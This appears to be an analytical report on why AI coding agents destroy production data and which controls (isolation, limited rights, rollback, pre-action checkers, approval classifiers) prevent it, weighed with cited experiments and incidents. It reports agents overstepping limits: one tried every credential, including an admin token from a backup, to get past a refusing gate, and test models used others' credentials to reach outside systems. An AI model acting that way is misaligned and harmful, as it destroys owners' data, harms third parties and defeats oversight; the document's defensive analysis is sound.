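A check in the service that carries out the deletion also covers requests that bypass the harness. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment in which a check at the destructive operation refused one agent seven times during a single task. The agent tried every credential it had, including an administrator's token from a backup of a settings file, and none worked.

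The gate refused requests in five of 90 steps, all from the OpenCode harness. That is too few to estimate how often agents would make such requests, but the refusals didn't depend on the agent's instructions or on which environment it believed it was in. A service can also easily look up a resource's owner, last use and backups because it already stores that information. But customers can't add such a gate to a provider's API themselves.

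## Where these views disagree and what the evidence says

Most of the disagreement is over whether a team can leave out a particular defence. People argue for leaving one out because staging seems safe without it, because they think another company should have prevented the problem, or because the defence makes testing less realistic or the agent less useful.

### Whether a staging label should ever relax a control

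Staging exists so that people can break things with little harm, and applying the same check to a scratch database as to a live one wastes their time. But if an environment is wrongly labelled staging, relaxing the check removes protection it needs.

The risk depends on whether a control relies on the environment's label. A control is label-dependent if changing the label, without changing what the agent can reach, changes what the control does. Examples are an approval setting that switches off in staging, a classifier that treats the word "staging" in the user's request as a reason to allow a deletion, and a backup job that copies only databases marked as production. A label-independent control works the same way whatever the environment is called. Examples are a network with no route to production, a database account that can't drop tables, and Railway's 48-hour delay, which applies to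 every deleted volume.

A control that works the same way whatever the environment is called can still be weak. Madden describes a Prisma 8 setting that refuses any DELETE command without a WHERE clause, which selects the rows to delete, but a clause that matches every row gets past it. Some controls depend on identifying the caller instead. Since version 6.15, Prisma has refused its most destructive commands when it detects that an agent is running them, until a person consents. This check also ignores the environment's name, but it fails if Prisma doesn't recognise the agent.

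A team can check whether its control depends on the environment label by creating a worthless database labelled staging and trying to delete it, then repeating the test with the label changed to production. If the results differ, the control depends on the label.

Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands in the company's own experiment. The following example applies that rate to otherwise invented numbers. Suppose agents in sessions labelled staging issue 1,000 destructive commands (ones that delete or overwrite something), and 2% of them, or 20, would hit production. If the staging label turns off all checks, all 20 go through. A check that stops 89% lets through 20 × 0.11 = 2.2. If the team can recover from 95% of those using independent backups, 2.2 × 0.05 = 0.11 permanent losses remain.

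"Independent" means that whatever destroys the data can't also destroy the backup. If the same call deletes both, the recovery rate falls from 95% to zero and permanent losses return to 2.2.

| Controls in staging | Permanent losses per 1,000 commands |
|---|---|
| No check; the same call deletes the backups | 20 |
| No check; independent recovery | 1 |
| Check stops 89%; the same call deletes the backups | 2.2 |
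| Check stops 89%; independent recovery | 0.11 |
| Check stops one in eight; independent recovery | 0.9 |

The last row is included because 89% is too optimistic for commands that look harmless. In Wu and colleagues' tests with tools that secretly did damage, auto mode prevented only about one in eight of the harms. That figure is rough because the runs with and without auto mode used different harnesses. The human testers in Anthropic's experiment did about as badly with plainly dangerous commands.

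In this example, independent recovery alone leaves fewer permanent losses than the 89% check alone. Checks are still useful because recovery takes time. PocketOS eventually got its data back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without their bookings.

The argument for relaxing checks is that the other 980 commands were harmless. When Wu and colleagues gave their approver the conversation but no record of what a command did, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks and cut harm by about three quarters. At those rates, the approver would block 606 harmless commands in the example and save about 15 production resources, or about 40 needless blocks for each resource saved. Most owners would accept that ratio if they saw the figures, but developers mostly see the blocks and may turn the check off. With independent recovery, most of the 15 losses would have been temporary anyway, so there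 would be about 800 needless blocks for each permanent loss avoided.

Operators can therefore reasonably relax a check in an environment labelled staging when controls that don't depend on the label already limit the damage. For example, an operator can skip approvals in a runtime that has no route to production. Adding checks because of a production label is also fairly safe, since a wrong label causes only some unnecessary prompts. A staging label shouldn't remove the last protection for a resource that nobody can restore.

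The 2% is invented because nobody seems to have published how often staging environments can reach production. A large company could measure this by placing a worthless marker in production and checking whether each staging runtime can reach it. If the true rate were one in a million, relaxing checks would be much easier to defend.

### Whether the model or the infrastructure is at fault

The people and companies involved give different answers, and each has an interest in the answer it gives.

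| Party | Where it places the fault | Its interest |
|---|---|---|
| Crane | Cursor's guardrails, and Railway's API, tokens and backups | His company lost customers' data, and he had contacted lawyers |
| Railway, through Abdelwahab | The agent's reading of its task and an over-broad token, but also its own API | It hosted the database and sells hosting to people who use agents |
| Prisma, through Madden | Database tools, including Prisma's older versions | It was promoting a new version |
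| Amazon | User error and a misconfigured role | It sells both Kiro and the cloud service |
| Anthropic, in July | Mostly the harness and operations | It sells the models |

A company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, but admissions against that interest deserve extra weight. Railway acknowledged that its API lacked the undo period that its dashboard had. In September, Anthropic added biased reasoning and recklessness to its explanation, which made its models look worse than its July account had. Even in July, it wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

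Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far a Railway token's access can be limited. Crane writes that nobody can limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one project and one environment. Railway's documentation supports Abdelwahab's claim that tokens can be limited to one environment, but also Crane's claim that they can't be limited by operation.

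Crane puts off discussing the model's responsibility until a later post. He demands five remedies, none of which requires a better model. Four are changes to services, such as a confirmation by text message or email that an agent can't complete, and the fifth is that vendors stop relying on prompts as the only safety layer. He rejects the argument that he should have used a better model, because he was running Anthropic's flagship with explicit safety rules. His case shows that a strong model with written rules can fail, but one case can't show how much more often a weaker model would.

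Experiments that change one component at a time are better evidence. Wu and colleagues also used SABER, a benchmark of software tasks in which carrying out the request naively causes harm. On 682 of its tasks, with no approver, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% and one using GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 19.7%. Adding Caper, their checker, to the GLM agent reduced its rate to 6.7%. Changing the model and changing the infrastructure both made a large difference here.

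When a tool concealed the damage, switching from DeepSeek to GLM lowered the rate of harm only from 91.2% to 71.6%, while Caper prevented most of the remaining harm. A more careful model can't easily avoid damage it can't detect. The tasks were designed to be dangerous, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* provides weaker evidence in the model's favour. With neutral instructions and no gate to stop them, agents crossed a forbidden boundary in four of 60 runs. The paper attributes the low rate to the agents themselves, but under rules fixed in advance, every comparison ended in "no verdict".

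"Fault" can also mean several things. If it means cause, the PocketOS deletion required both an agent that guessed and a service that carried out its command. Removing either would have saved the database, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the loss each caused. If it means who could most easily have prevented the loss, Railway is a good answer, because it extended its delay to the API within a week, which protected all its customers. In the security tests, the models attacked organisations that weren't involved, so the easiest prevention was for the companies running the tests to close the network. If fault means who should pay, the answer depends on contracts and law.

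Rerunning incidents could settle much of the question of what caused them. Anthropic has rerun its own incidents with different models and edited evidence. Someone with the PocketOS session log could do the same against a dummy Railway account, changing the model, the token's scope and the deletion delay one at a time. No one seems to have published a rerun of this kind.

### How realistic a test environment must be

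The paired tasks used by Wu and colleagues show that a test can give the wrong result for production when the test environment differs by just one file. A team that tried the command only in the harmless project would not learn what it does in the other.

*DevOps-Gym* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on building, monitoring and repairing software, notes that research on operating live systems is "often confined to simulated environments". Its own tasks use real code repositories, but according to *FDE-Bench* (2026), a related benchmark, it leaves out infrastructure management and the automated pipelines that test and release code, because these depend on changeable outside systems such as cloud APIs. The PocketOS and Grigorev losses both happened through cloud services of that kind, so a good DevOps-Gym score is weak evidence that an agent would avoid such losses.

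Some researchers now build more realistic tests. *InfraBench* (2026) runs agents on containers, clusters of virtual machines, physical servers and managed Kubernetes, a service for running many containers together. It checks whether a repair lasts and whether the agent cleaned up afterwards, and it audits the agent's actions for risk. These projects show that researchers consider realism worth the expense, but not how many faults a simpler test would miss. The literature seems to lack a direct comparison of the same tasks run with and without real data or a live network.

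The risks of a live network are better documented. In July, Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a team that tried live internet access for 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any unauthorised access, so it might have concluded that live access was safe. This estimate is rough because it treats runs as independent, although four of the six involved the same company.

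A more realistic simulation also makes it harder for an agent to notice a mistake from how the environment looks, so its operator has to rely more on a barrier outside the agent.

Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. Operators can avoid part of that conflict by separating what an agent can see from what it can change. A masked copy of production has realistic data, but deleting it does no harm. A separate cloud account has the provider's real API without any production resources. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to approved package registries, because whatever the agent downloads stays in the container and rollback removes it. The operator would have to allow only downloads, since an upload leaves the container, as Mythos 5's package did.

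These substitutes can't reproduce everything about production. A masked copy has no live customers, and a payment company's test service may behave differently from its real one. A team could estimate what it loses by using them if it took every fault that reached production in a year and tried to reproduce it on a masked copy without internet access. If nearly all of them reappeared, there would be little reason to give an agent a more realistic environment.

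### What safety costs in autonomy

Most of these controls would save time for someone who approves every command by hand, but they would slow down someone who runs an agent with no checks.

| Control | Measured cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | 0.4 interruptions per task | 0.9 for Claude Code alone |
| Codex's sandbox | 0.4 interruptions and 1.8 tool calls per task | 0.9 and 1.0 for Claude Code alone |
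| Yan's copy of the project folder | 1.8 seconds for one installation | 4.7 seconds for the installation itself |
| Caper | Median of 3.2 seconds per approval, plus 0.5 seconds per allowed command or 1.5 per blocked one | 3.3 seconds per approval for the same approver without observed effects |
| Caper, cost of model use | $0.019 per task | $0.017 without observed effects |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. Delaying an agent also matters less than interrupting a person. If an agent runs 100 commands a day, Yan's delay adds three minutes in total, which nobody may notice, but prompting a person 100 times would be a serious nuisance.

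Most of the remaining interruptions occur when the agent works outside its project folder. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, YoloFS and Codex never interrupted the user for work inside the folder, while Claude Code did so 0.8 times per task. Outside the folder, the rates were much closer, at 0.9 for YoloFS, 0.8 for Codex and 1.1 for Claude Code. A real user would probably be interrupted more often, because the test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could.

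Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. None of the figures above includes that work.

A control can also leave tasks undone. The GLM agent safely completed 48.6% of the SABER tasks with Caper and 57.4% without it. Harmful results fell by 13 percentage points, so the trade looks worthwhile. Wu and colleagues report that the total number of safe outcomes hardly changed, but this includes tasks the agent declined or paused, which somebody still has to finish.

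Removing prompts can leave the agent to catch damage itself. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS on their 102 tasks with hidden damage, which the agent had to notice and undo. The agent restored an earlier state in 66 runs, and 35.3% of all runs ended in harm. The test apparently had no user to review the changes at the end, a step YoloFS relies on.

According to Anthropic, business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If auto mode caused the increase, this safety check gives users more autonomy than manual approval does. But keener users may have adopted it first, and the number of changes doesn't measure their value. At Gusto, one of the customers, the classifier refused at least once in about 10% of sessions.

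Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, perhaps because they used agents more. Most said agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervision mentally demanding. In more than half of the responses about what would lead them to grant more autonomy, developers wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible.

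According to the survey, isolation and rollback are part of why developers are willing to let agents work alone. But the sample wasn't representative, and people may not accept in practice what they say they would. The survey also found that the autonomy developers gave agents varied more between developers than between kinds of work, so a company's average could hide a few people who check almost nothing.

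To compare security controls fairly, researchers would randomly assign developers in one company to different controls, then measure the tasks finished, the minutes developers spent supervising agents, and the damage done. Real damage is too rare to measure this way, so researchers would have to plant decoy databases and record how often agents deleted them.

### The five views against each kind of labelling failure

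The verdicts below are inferences from the published accounts, not test results. They assume each control is implemented well: the agent looks up its target before changing anything, isolation leaves no network path or production credential in the runtime, permission limits cover every credential the agent could find, the agent can't delete the backups, and the checker has facts about the target as well as the command.

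In the table, "limited" means some harm would still have occurred. Isolation does well partly because of the assumption that the agent could have done its job without production access, which wasn't true of Kiro's repair. For the security tests, the verdict on prior checks relies on Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

| Labelling failure | Agent checks where it is | Isolation | Few rights | Rollback | Check before the action |
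|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credential covers more than its owner knew (PocketOS) | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Limited | Prevented |
| A live address in a disposable slot (Supabase) | Prevented | Prevented, if the agent had worked on a copy | Prevented, if the account couldn't drop tables | Limited | Prevented |
| One database serves two environments (Replit) | Missed, because the identifiers match | Prevented, but only with a second database | Limited, because development needs write access | Limited | Prevented, if the checker looked at recent use |
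| A wrong record of what is live (Grigorev) | Prevented, by listing the state file | Prevented, with separate accounts | Prevented, if the agent could delete only what it had created | Limited | Prevented, if approval covered only listed resources |
| A prompt wrongly says there is no internet access (security tests) | Limited, because models explained away the evidence | Prevented | Missed, because the agents used other people's credentials | Missed, because nobody can undo the reading of data | Probably prevented |
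| A test copy links to live files (Windows junctions) | Prevented, by listing the files' real locations | Prevented, if the live folder was out of reach | Prevented, if the account couldn't change live files | Limited | Prevented, by listing the files' real locations |
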